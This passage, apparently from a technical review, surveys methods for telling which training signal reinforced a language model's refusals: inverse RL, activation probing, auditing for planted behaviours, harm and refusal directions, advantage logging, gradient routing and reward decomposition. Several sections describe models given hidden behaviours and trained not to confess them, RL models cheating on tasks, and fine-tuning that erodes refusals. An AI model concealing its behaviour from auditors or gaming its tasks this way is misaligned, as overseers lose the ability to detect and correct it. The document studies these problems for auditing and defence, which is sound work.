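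This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers chose which text to label positive for each group of models. They labeled toxic text positive for the models trained to be toxic, and the probes did about as well as on the other models. A probe that only detected toxicity would do well on both groups, and a language model may represent toxicity before any fine-tuning. Running the same probes on the original models would show how much of the signal fine-tuning added.

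The researchers also switched off internal features that GPT-4 had classified as relevant to the film-review task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and didn't change in the third. These features evidently contributed to the policy's reward in the first two models.

Even perfect recovery of the word ratings wouldn't have revealed how many scores the developer used. A reward for positive words and a cost for negative ones, combined with a multiplier of 1, would give the same total as a single score. The helpful-and-harmless data has a similar problem, because its labels already merge the two qualities.

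### Inferring the reward from what a model writes

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to two Pythia models, with 70 and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to be less toxic. Their method fits a reward that scores text from after training higher than text from before. The reward is a single linear layer on top of the original model.

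On 500 online comments, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, compared with 50% for guessing. Both did slightly better than the reward model used in training. A faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as the original, so these scores measure how well the recovered rewards detect toxicity and are weaker evidence of how closely they match the training signal. It is also unclear how much of the signal came from the trained policy, because the paper describes the training pairs both as outputs of the two models and as sentences from a labeled pool of comments.

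Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new policies. The table shows how often the models wrote toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead to toxic continuations.

| Model | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the true reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |

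The recovered reward worked about as well as the true one for the smaller model. Even the true reward hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, so there was little effect for the recovered reward to reproduce.

The fitting procedure produced 60 versions of the reward, one after each pass through the data. Joselowitz and colleagues examined eight that classified toxic text about equally well. Some gave toxic text large penalties, which resemble a cost signal, while others gave non-toxic text large rewards, which resemble a reward signal. Adding a constant to every score can turn one into the other, and the constant can't be detected by comparing responses. The researchers regard this ambiguity as a strength because it offers several plausible readings of the feedback, but it makes it harder for an investigator to tell which signal the developer used.

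*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, estimates a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. Its Bayesian method starts with a broad range and narrows it using pairs of completions, one from the trained model and one from the baseline model. The team tested it on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

For models trained on a helpfulness reward, the recovered reward scored the trained model's completion higher in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For models trained to avoid toxicity, the baseline model was also trained on the recovered reward. When that reward came from only the first of five rounds of evidence, the new policy exploited its errors, avoiding toxic words by writing repetitive text that broke off abruptly. With rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

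The method's uncertainty estimates may be unreliable. Processing the evidence in five rounds narrowed the range of plausible rewards far more than processing it in one, although accuracy was similar. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether evidence arrives all at once or in parts, so if both versions used the same data, the extra certainty must have come from the method's approximations.

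Bou and colleagues tested toxicity and helpfulness in separate runs, each with one reward. The same approach would have trouble separating two scores in one run, even with unlimited data. Suppose an auditor knows that λ was 1 and has worked out that the combined score (helpfulness minus cost) is 2 higher for the refusal of the serial-killer question than for the complete answer. Before seeing any evidence, the auditor thought each score was equally likely to favor either response, with a standard deviation of 4 for the difference between the two responses on each score.

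The estimated helpfulness of the refusal is then 1 higher than that of the complete answer, with a standard deviation of 2.8, which gives a 64% chance that the refusal scored higher on helpfulness. The refusal actually scored 4 lower. More completions from the same policy wouldn't correct this error, because they would only reduce the uncertainty in the combined score.

### Finding the subject of the training data

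Some researchers look for the content of the training data rather than a reward. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They had the weights from before and after fine-tuning but treated the training data as unknown.

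In one experiment, researchers ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 texts unrelated to the training data and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations on the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, a technique called steering. Both methods tended to reveal the subject of the training data. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and the word that best matched its activation difference was "cat".

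Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each model had been trained on. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad training objective for 91% of the 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the activation results identified most of the specific details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

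The method seems to depend on how uniform the training data is. If every example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always being slightly biased toward baking. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and the agents largely failed when the two were mixed in equal amounts. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no trace.

RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness covers many subjects, so it's probably closer to chat tuning than to a dataset about cakes. A run trained only on questions about weapons might leave a readable trace of weapons and refusals. That trace would show what the training was about, but it could be the same whether a high helpfulness score or a low cost had reinforced the refusals.

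### Auditing for planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an investigator can discover a behaviour without the original model for comparison. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They planted each behaviour with example conversations or with documents that described it, so they used no reward or cost model.

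The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told that the model had a planted behaviour. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

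Tools that examine the internals of the model helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and then given one form of training against disclosure, but the rate stayed near 34% for models trained on example conversations. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

Ordinary chat is a reasonable baseline for comparing tools, but it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed without access to the model. Such an agent might sometimes find the right answer by making ten guesses at typical concerns about AI systems.

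Success also varied widely between behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent identified an animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. A behaviour is easy to find if it appears in ordinary answers, but finding one that appears only in special circumstances may require the right prompt.

These audits look for what the model does. If the planted behaviour had been a refusal, a successful audit would have found the refusal and perhaps the topics that trigger it. Finding out which score had reinforced it would take a further step.

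### What models report about their own training

Another method is to ask the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often stated the planted behaviour when asked. They call this a confession and suggest it means the models are aware of the behaviour.

The models that learned from documents may simply have been repeating them in these reports. The documents described a fictional system with the planted behaviour, and the researchers then prompted the models to act as that system. This can't explain every confession, because models that learned from example conversations had no such descriptions to repeat and still confessed, though less often.

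The researchers then trained the models not to confess. Confessions became much rarer, but the planted behaviours remained stronger than in the original Llama model. A model's reports about its behaviour therefore depend on both the behaviour and how the model was trained to talk about it.

A model's report of why it behaves as it does would be harder to trust. In the matched runs described earlier, a different score reinforced the refusal in each run, but the two policies had identical weights. If asked which score had reinforced the refusal, the two models would be equally likely to give any particular answer. Any answer would be wrong for one of the two runs.

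### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A refusal might depend on recognizing that a request is harmful, or on surface features that usually go with harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this difference inside Llama2-Chat 7B, Llama3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B. The researchers had the models' weights and sets of harmful and harmless requests, but did not know which training signal had produced the refusals.

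One study compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the end of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests that it refused. After the formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The activations therefore seemed to reflect harmfulness at the earlier position and the decision to refuse at the later one.

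To test this, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, each by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. Steering Llama3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering it along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

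Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task where the two would have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect.

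*HARC* (2026) also reports separate directions in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, they differ most in the later layers.

These signals help explain individual answers. Llama2-Chat sometimes refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous, even though its activations at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmless requests, so the refusals probably came from something other than recognizing harm. Zhao and colleagues also used the signal as a safety filter. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of the harmful requests that had got past the model through persuasive wording, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. Llama Guard 3 did better on requests hidden in jailbreak templates, catching 91.4% to the filter's 53.5%.

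### Why a harm signal doesn't point to a cost model

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal in Llama2-Chat, whose policy was trained with only one score for each response. Separate directions therefore don't require separate advantages, and a model that represents harm and uses it to refuse was not necessarily trained with a cost model.

The ability to recognize harm may also come from pretraining, since ordinary text contains many warnings and descriptions of crimes and injuries. The evidence for this is indirect. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after all the training that follows pretraining. The direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones barely changed. The refusal direction did change, and the original model's version had little effect in the trained model. But the trained model's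 version worked in the original model, which suggests that some of the mechanism for refusing was already there. The study didn't test a separate harmfulness direction.

Later fine-tuning can affect the two signals differently. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests being answered. The models began to comply with other harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of those requests hardly changed.

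*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) found a larger change in models fine-tuned on harmful material for code generation. The probability that an answer opened with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and the directions related to harmfulness turned by 54.4° on average. With a defence designed to preserve refusals during this training, they turned by 20.4°.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the measurements differ. Zhao and colleagues measured whether a request's activations were closer to the harmful group or the harmless group, and a request can stay closer to the same group even if the direction between the groups changes. But the second result shows that harmful fine-tuning can change how a model represents harm. A change in a harmfulness direction therefore doesn't show that a cost model caused it.

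A stronger experiment would start several policies from the same model, train some with a cost signal and others without one, and track both directions throughout training. If only the policies trained with a cost signal changed, this would show that the signal affected how they represent harm. It still wouldn't show what reinforced a particular refusal. If removing the harmfulness direction made the model stop refusing, this would show that the refusal now depends on recognizing harm, but annotators who judged harmful answers unhelpful could have produced the same dependence through the helpfulness score alone.

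### A direct test

None of these studies compares finished policies trained with separate critics to policies trained with a single critic. Such a test should give the policies a behaviour with a known cause. The behaviour should preferably be neutral, such as ending each answer with a question, because investigators would tend to guess that a refusal came from harmlessness training.

For each run, a coin toss determines whether this habit adds 1 to the reward or subtracts 1 from the cost. At λ = 1, either change raises the combined score by 0.5, so both versions encourage the habit equally. All runs use the same starting policy, prompts, reward model and cost model. Investigators then receive the finished policies under code names and must identify, for each policy, which score encouraged the habit.

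The experiment needs several versions to separate the possible sources of a trace.

| Version | Purpose | Expected result if separation leaves no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs with the same seed and identical combined advantages, but different causes | Checks for other routes by which the separate scores reach the policy | The policies are the same apart from hardware rounding |
| Separate critics, several random restarts | Tests whether investigators can identify the cause in ordinary training | About half the guesses are right |
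| A single critic, with the same restarts | Shows whether any success depends on separate critics | The same success rate as with separate critics |
| Separate critics and a single critic, with the same changing λ | Tests whether the timing of the habit reveals its cause | Possible success with checkpoints, at the same rate for both |

In the first version, the developer saves the combined advantages from one run and reuses them in the other, because two sets of trained critics would make slightly different errors. Hardware rounding can also make repeated runs differ slightly, so the developer repeats one run exactly to measure that difference. The policies from the two original runs should differ by no more than this. A larger difference would suggest that the separate scores had reached the policy by another route, such as a shared network or separate clipping.

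The last version is useful because a changing multiplier affects the two causes differently. If λ rises from 0.5 to 2, the weight on a bonus in the reward falls from 0.67 to 0.33, while the weight on a bonus in the cost rises from 0.33 to 0.67. A habit that spread early would suggest that the bonus was in the reward, and one that spread late would suggest that it was in the cost. An investigator would need checkpoints and a record of λ to use this clue, which would also be available with a single critic.

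The investigators should be able to practise on labeled runs, then commit to an answer for each test run before learning any of the causes. They should also have to pick out the trained habit from a list that includes untrained ones. If they can't find the habit, their failure to identify its cause is only weak evidence that the policy contains no trace.

The number of runs matters more than the number of responses examined, because all the responses in a run share the same cause. With 40 test runs, investigators who were guessing would have about a 4% chance of getting 26 or more right. If they could identify the cause 70% of the time, they would get at least 26 right in about four out of five experiments. A score of 20 out of 40 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 66%, so ruling out a weak trace would take many more runs.

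## Designs that keep the reasons readable

Once training combines the helpfulness and cost advantages, the policy update no longer shows which score was responsible for it. A developer who wants to know this later has to keep the information in records outside the policy, in the policy's parameters, or in the process that generates text. Each of these designs helps answer a different question.

| Design | Where the separate information is | What someone can learn from it |
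|---|---|---|
| Log of both advantages | Outside the policy | Which score pushed a recorded response up or down at each update |
| Saved critics | Outside the policy | What score a critic expects a partly written response to get |
| Influence scores | Outside the policy | Which training episodes made a behaviour more likely |
| One model per score, then averaged | Parameters | What training on each score alone did |
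| Gradient routing | Parameters | What the model does without the part that certain data trained |
| Trade-off as an input | Parameters and input | How behaviour changes when someone requests a different trade-off |
| Scores combined during generation | Generation | Why the system picked this response over the other candidates |
| Separate action values | Generation | Which expected rewards favor one action over another |

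### A log of both advantages

The cheapest design is to save the advantages before merging them. Suppose the log entry for the first token of a refusal shows a helpfulness advantage of −1, a cost advantage of −2 and a multiplier λ of 1. Before scaling, the combined advantage is

$$\hat A^R - \lambda \hat A^C = -1 - 1\times(-2) = +1$$

The update pushed the refusal's probability up. Helpfulness counted against the refusal, so the cost signal is what reinforced it.

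The next table adds two later refusals of the same question. The last three columns include the division by $1+\lambda$.

| Update | λ | Helpfulness advantage | Cost advantage | Share from helpfulness | Share from cost | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.50 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 60 | 0.5 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| 200 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.50 |

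Someone who saved only the combined advantage would see three identical updates. In the full log, cost contributed 1.85 in total and helpfulness contributed −0.35, even though helpfulness was the main reason for update 60.

The log should also include the text of each response, the update number, λ and the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Without the ratio, a reader can't tell whether clipping switched off the update for a token with a large advantage. If the method splits the KL penalty between the two signals, as Safe RLHF does, the log should list the penalty separately. Otherwise, part of the penalty for drifting from the reference model looks like a judgement about helpfulness or harm.

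Storage isn't a serious obstacle. Storing four numbers per token, at four bytes each, takes 8 GB for a million 500-token responses if each response is used in one update. By comparison, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB at two bytes per weight.

The log is an accurate record of the update even if the critics were wrong. If the cost critic predicted too much harm, it inflated the refusal's advantage, and the update used that inflated value. The log therefore shows how the cost signal affected the update, but not whether the refusal was less harmful than the alternatives.

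A log of advantages doesn't measure how much each response's probability changed, because equal advantages can produce gradients that differ in size and direction. The log also covers only responses that the policy wrote during training, so it has no entry for a model's refusal of a new question, which the model may have learned from refusals of other questions.

### Why saved critics aren't enough

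Keeping the reward and cost critics after training would not replace a log, because a critic only predicts a score. To reconstruct an update, someone would also need the score the response actually received, the value of λ at the time and the critic as it was then.

For the serial-killer question, the advantages depend heavily on which point in training the critics come from. When the policy refused half the time, the refusal's first token had advantages of −2 for helpfulness and −3 for cost. Once the policy refuses 95% of the time, accurate critics predict −0.8 for helpfulness and −2.7 for cost before the first token. Recalculating the advantages with these critics gives −0.2 and −0.3, a tenth of the original values.

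The signs are still right in this example, but they can change too. Suppose the policy later learns to refuse while suggesting somewhere to get help, and the cost model scores these answers even lower. A plain refusal then gets a higher cost score than the saved critic predicts, so its cost advantage is positive, even though the cost signal reinforced plain refusals earlier in training.

Having a cost critic doesn't show that training used a cost signal. A developer could train a policy on helpfulness alone and then fit a cost critic to its responses. This critic would also predict a low cost after "I cannot".

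Critics are more useful to a developer who examines them during training. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues gave simulated robots and a spacecraft a separate value estimate for each part of the reward, and trained the policy on the weighted sum. They measured a component's influence by the size of the difference between the policy gradients with and without it.

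A component with a large value has almost no influence on which action the agent prefers if that value is nearly the same for every action. Similarly, a cost critic that predicts −3 for every possible continuation does not affect which continuation becomes more likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues found that separate estimates initially made learning worse across the eight tasks they tested. After they changed how the agent chose between two sets of estimates and reduced conflicts between the components' gradients, the agent did slightly better than one with a single estimate. The influence measure describes only the moment when it is calculated, so a developer who wants a record of past causes would have to save it throughout training.

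### Tracing behaviour to training episodes

Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to a behaviour, so it can help with the log's two gaps. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, adapted it to PPO. To explain why an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, they give each training record $z_i$ the score

$$I_i = \sum_j \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_j}(a \mid s),\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta_j, z_i) \big\rangle$$

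where $L$ is the PPO objective for that record and the sum runs over the steps that used it. The score is positive if training on the record moved the weights in a direction that made the action more likely.

Hu and colleagues store one advantage per record. As long as clipping has no effect, a record's gradient is its combined advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, so its influence score is the combined advantage times a similarity between the record and the behaviour. A developer who logged both the reward and cost advantages could therefore split the score into a reward part and a cost part.

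Suppose the refusal of a question about poisons has a similarity of 0.4 to the refusal of the serial-killer question, with a reward advantage of −1 and a cost advantage of −2. At λ = 1, the combined advantage is (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5, so the influence is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, made up of −0.2 from helpfulness and +0.4 from cost. Adding up these contributions over all the records would show how each signal affected the serial-killer refusal, including through training on other questions.

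In a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues traced how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, they were records of similar situations. If language models learn to refuse in the same way, a log of one question would leave out much of what first taught the model to refuse it.

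They also found that the records most harmful to learning often had inaccurate advantages, many with the wrong sign. Logging the advantages separately would help a developer find out whether an error came from the reward critic or the cost critic.

Most of the evidence comes from using the scores to filter data. With the harmful records removed, agents in standard control and navigation tasks needed 20% to 67% fewer training rounds to match ordinary training. For a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained to be less toxic, filtering removed about half the data and cut total running time to about a quarter. These results show that the scores can identify bad training data on average, but they are weaker evidence that the scores correctly explain a particular behaviour.

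The method follows a record's effect through only one round of training, but a record also changes what the policy writes next, and therefore what it learns from later. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates what would have happened after several rounds without the record. In a simulated moon landing, some records that seemed harmful within one round turned out to help over a longer period.

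Liu and colleagues tested the estimates by removing groups of records, retraining the agent and comparing the actual effects with the predicted ones. The table shows the rank correlations for two simulated robots. A correlation of 1 would mean the predicted order was exactly right.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| One-round gradient similarity | 0.06 | 0.14 |
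| RL-IF, ignoring changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF, including changes in later data | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF is clearly better than the one-round method, but a correlation of about 0.2 is still low, and the test covered only two rounds. The result suggests that developers can ignore how a record changes later data, which reduces the computation needed. On the toxicity task, training with RL-IF filtering was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as training with one-round filtering.

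RL-IF assumes smooth updates, so Liu and colleagues replaced PPO's clipping with a KL penalty. They also derived RL-IF for plain gradient descent, although developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. To use RL-IF on a long run, a developer would have to save the training data and many checkpoints. For now, influence scores are better for finding episodes worth examining than for determining whether the reward or cost score caused a behaviour.

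### One model per score

A developer can also train a separate policy on each score. *Rewarded soups* averages the weights of such policies after training, according to *Rewarded soups* (2023). With one policy $\theta_R$ trained on helpfulness and another $\theta_C$ trained on harmlessness, both from the same starting model, the merged policy is

$$\theta = (1-w)\,\theta_R + w\,\theta_C$$

Changing $w$ gives a new trade-off without further training. The paper reports that this worked consistently on several large-scale tasks and came close to the best available trade-offs, where no score can improve unless another gets worse.

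Suppose the starting model refuses the serial-killer question half the time, so its log-odds of refusing are 0. Helpfulness training lowers them to −2 and harmlessness training raises them to 3. If the log-odds changed in proportion to the weights, an equal mixture would have log-odds of 0.5 and refuse 62% of the time. A mixture with $w = 0.3$ would refuse 38% of the time. Neural networks aren't linear in this way, so the developer would need to measure the actual refusal rates.

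The separate policies are good evidence of what each training run reinforced or suppressed. If $\theta_C$ refuses more often than the starting model and $\theta_R$ refuses less often, then harmlessness training reinforced refusing and helpfulness training suppressed it, since the two runs otherwise differ only by chance.

The merged model alone doesn't contain this evidence. At $w = 0.5$, adding any change to $\theta_R$ and subtracting the same change from $\theta_C$ leaves the average unchanged. An observer therefore also needs the starting model, the value of $w$ and at least one of the separate policies.

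This design requires a full training run for each score. The separate runs also don't show what joint training would have done, because each policy learns only from its own responses. A model trained only to be helpful may give detailed answers to dangerous questions, so a developer who keeps it for later inspection has to store it securely.

### Routing updates to different parameters

Gradient routing keeps the information inside a single model by controlling which parameters learn from which data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this with a mask for each training example. The whole network still produces the output, but the mask blocks or weakens the gradient in the parts that shouldn't learn from that example.

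One experiment used a small grid in which an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost. The agent had two expert networks, one for each destination, and a third network that set how much to use each expert. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, they updated only the matching expert and trained the third network to select it. When they couldn't, they updated everything as usual.

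After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert, and the agent headed for diamonds. This worked to some extent even when they could identify the destination only 1% of the time. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much information.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once a part of the network has learned something useful from routed data, the model also uses that part on similar unrouted data, so other parts are less likely to learn the same thing. When they routed a language model's updates for the word "California" to a single internal dimension, that dimension also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

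Absorption helps a developer who wants to remove a behaviour, but it makes the parameters a less exact record of training, because the part assigned to one kind of data can also hold what the model learned from other data. Cloud and colleagues also report that results depend heavily on which data and parameters the developer chooses, and that routing can reduce performance on the data the model is supposed to handle well.

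In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning of language models. They added two adapters, small sets of new parameters, to a frozen model. They trained only one adapter on responses that a monitor flagged as cheating on the task, and both on all other responses. After training, they deleted the adapter that had learned from the flagged responses.

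On an arithmetic task, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cheated in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version of the task where cheating was impossible. When Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every response and then deleted the same one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing evidently mattered as well as the deletion. Their method also requires training the model on a separate task with only the remaining adapter.

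The monitor determines where an update goes, so these experiments don't separate one score from another. A developer could adapt the design by sending the helpfulness gradient to one adapter and the cost gradient to the other. The matched runs with opposite causes would then produce different policies, because the helpfulness adapter would learn to avoid the refusal in one run and to favor it in the other.

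In such a design, Adam could cancel the constant weight λ on the cost gradients. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. If the cost adapter received only cost gradients multiplied by λ, the division would remove λ, and the adapter could change as fast with a tiny λ as with a large one. Ward and colleagues had a similar problem because they doubled the updates from flagged responses, and they solved it by estimating gradient sizes as if there were no routing.

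If deleting the cost adapter stopped the refusals, this would show that they now depend on that adapter, but not what training without a cost signal would have produced. Once the cost adapter has made refusals common, the policy rarely writes a complete answer, so the helpfulness adapter has few chances to learn from one.

### The trade-off as an input

SteerLM, described earlier, gives the policy the ratings it should aim for as part of its input. A developer can do the same with the weights on the scores. For each training prompt, the developer draws a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, shows it to the policy, and trains the policy to maximize

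$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, w)}\big[(1-w)\,R(x,y) - w\,C(x,y)\big]$$

A weight of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and 0.75 to λ = 3. One set of parameters then covers the whole range of trade-offs.

Suppose the trained model refuses the serial-killer question 20% of the time at $w = 0.2$ and 95% of the time at $w = 0.8$. This shows that its refusal rate now depends on the $w$ in its input, but doesn't prove that the cost score reinforced refusals during training. The policy could have learned the same pattern by imitating example conversations labeled with these weights, with no reward or cost model involved. Changing $w$ in a mixture of averaged models has the same limitation.

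The test is more informative with a record of how training worked. If the policy were ideal at every setting, comparing two values of $w$ would be as good as comparing two policies trained at different multipliers, which is enough to separate reward from cost. In practice, the policy uses shared parameters across settings, so updates at $w = 0.2$ also affect what the model does at $w = 0.8$.

The policy also has to learn a range of behaviours instead of one. A user who controls $w$ could set it to zero to ask for the most helpful answer regardless of harm, so the developer would probably have to restrict that input after training.

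### Combining the scores while writing

In the simplest version of LARA, the method from *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a frozen model writes several responses to a prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$.

The developer first chooses λ using a small set of prompts. The method samples responses from the frozen model, gives more weight to those with a high value of $R - \lambda C$, and estimates the average cost that would result. This cost never increases as λ rises, so a binary search finds the smallest λ that meets the cost limit.

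Suppose the frozen model refuses the serial-killer question half the time, the limit on average cost is −1.5, and the KL coefficient β is 1. A refusal costs −3 and a complete answer costs 3, so the system has to refuse 75% of the time to meet the limit. The reweighting makes the odds of a refusal $e^{6\lambda - 4}$, which reaches the required 3 to 1 at λ ≈ 0.85. The refusal then scores −1 + 0.85 × 3 = 1.55, and the complete answer scores 3 − 0.85 × 3 = 0.45.

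If the system has to choose between a complete answer and a refusal, it picks the refusal. The complete answer has the higher reward, so the cost term must have decided the choice, and setting λ to zero reverses it. But if all the candidates are refusals, the scores explain only why the system picked one refusal over another. The system refused because the frozen model produced only refusals, and the scores can't explain how that model learned to refuse.

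The paper treats λ as the exact solution for methods that rank complete responses. Picking the best of a few responses differs slightly from the reweighting in the formula, but the calculated λ still worked well in tests on two 3-billion-parameter models. With smaller values, responses exceeded the limit, and larger values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

Picking the best response gave the best trade-off among the methods that leave the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better. LARA also needs extra computation for every answer, because it has to generate several responses and compute two scores for each.

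λ had a clear effect when the Beaver reward and cost models were the judges, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. The paper concludes that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities, which is plausible. The Beaver models may also overstate λ's effect, because the method's own score models were trained on closely related preference data.

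LARA can also guide the choice of each token. One version uses CD-Q, an existing method that trains a value function to predict the score of a partly written response. This value function is a critic that helps choose the text instead of training the policy. CD-Q did better than methods that apply or adapt an ordinary reward model to unfinished responses. When LARA guides individual tokens, however, λ no longer guarantees that the average cost meets the limit.

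### Agents that choose from separate values

Some agents have no separate policy to reinforce. They predict the future reward for each possible action and take the action with the highest prediction. If such an agent makes a separate prediction for each kind of reward, it uses these predictions in every choice.

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used this design to speed up learning. Their agent, HRA, has one output layer, or head, for each component of the reward, and chooses the action with the highest total:

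$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_k Q_k(s,a)$$

Here $Q_k(s,a)$ is the predicted future reward of kind $k$ after action $a$ in situation $s$. In one task, an agent that collected fruit on a grid had one head for each of ten possible fruit locations. HRA learned much better than an agent that had the same network but was trained on the total reward.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain an agent's choice between two actions by subtracting one action's separate values from the other's. Suppose the values for firing a spacecraft's engine, compared with not firing, are 6 higher for avoiding a crash, 3 higher for landing safely, 1 higher for touching down on its legs and 7 lower for fuel. The total is 3 higher, so the agent fires.

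Such a list becomes hard to read when there are many kinds of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In this example, avoiding a crash and landing safely add up to 9, which exceeds the 7 for fuel, so the explanation can leave out the legs. It still includes fuel, because that disadvantage is why both advantages are needed.

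*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six later works that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes one of the methods built on HRA and reports that separate values didn't noticeably harm learning in a driving simulator.

The separate values can still be misleading. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested HRA in a small world with cliffs, gold and treasure. Standing directly below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall instead of stepping up to collect it. Its gold head predicted more gold if the episode continued, because that prediction was calculated as if the agent would get the gold next, which the agent as a whole never did.

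The error comes from how HRA trains its heads. After each action, HRA updates each head as if the agent will next do whatever is best for that kind of reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the action that the whole agent would choose:

$$Q_k(s,a) \leftarrow r_k + \gamma\,Q_k(s',a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a')$$

The arrow means training moves the prediction towards the value on the right. For small problems, where the agent can store every value in a table, this training provably converges to the best policy and to the correct value for each kind of reward. In the cliff world, the learned values closely matched the true ones, while HRA's were far off.

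In these designs, the split leaves a trace in the trained model. Two agents whose values add up to the same totals behave identically, but anyone with the weights can read their separate values. An observer can also remove the value for one kind of reward from the sum and see whether the choice changes. This shows whether that value affects the agent's current choice, but an agent trained without that reward might behave differently, because the other values were learned for the present policy.

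The closest equivalent for a language model is token-level LARA with separate critics for reward and cost. For "cannot" in the refusal "I cannot help", the expected reward falls by 1.4 and the expected cost by 2.1. At λ = 0.85, the net gain is −1.4 + 0.85 × 2.1 ≈ 0.39, so the drop in cost outweighs the drop in reward and makes the token more likely. The system multiplies this gain by a chosen strength and adds it to the log-probability that the frozen model gives the token. An observer can read the reward change, the cost change and the frozen model's log-probability separately, but that log-probability is still a single number that merges everything the frozen model learned in its own training.
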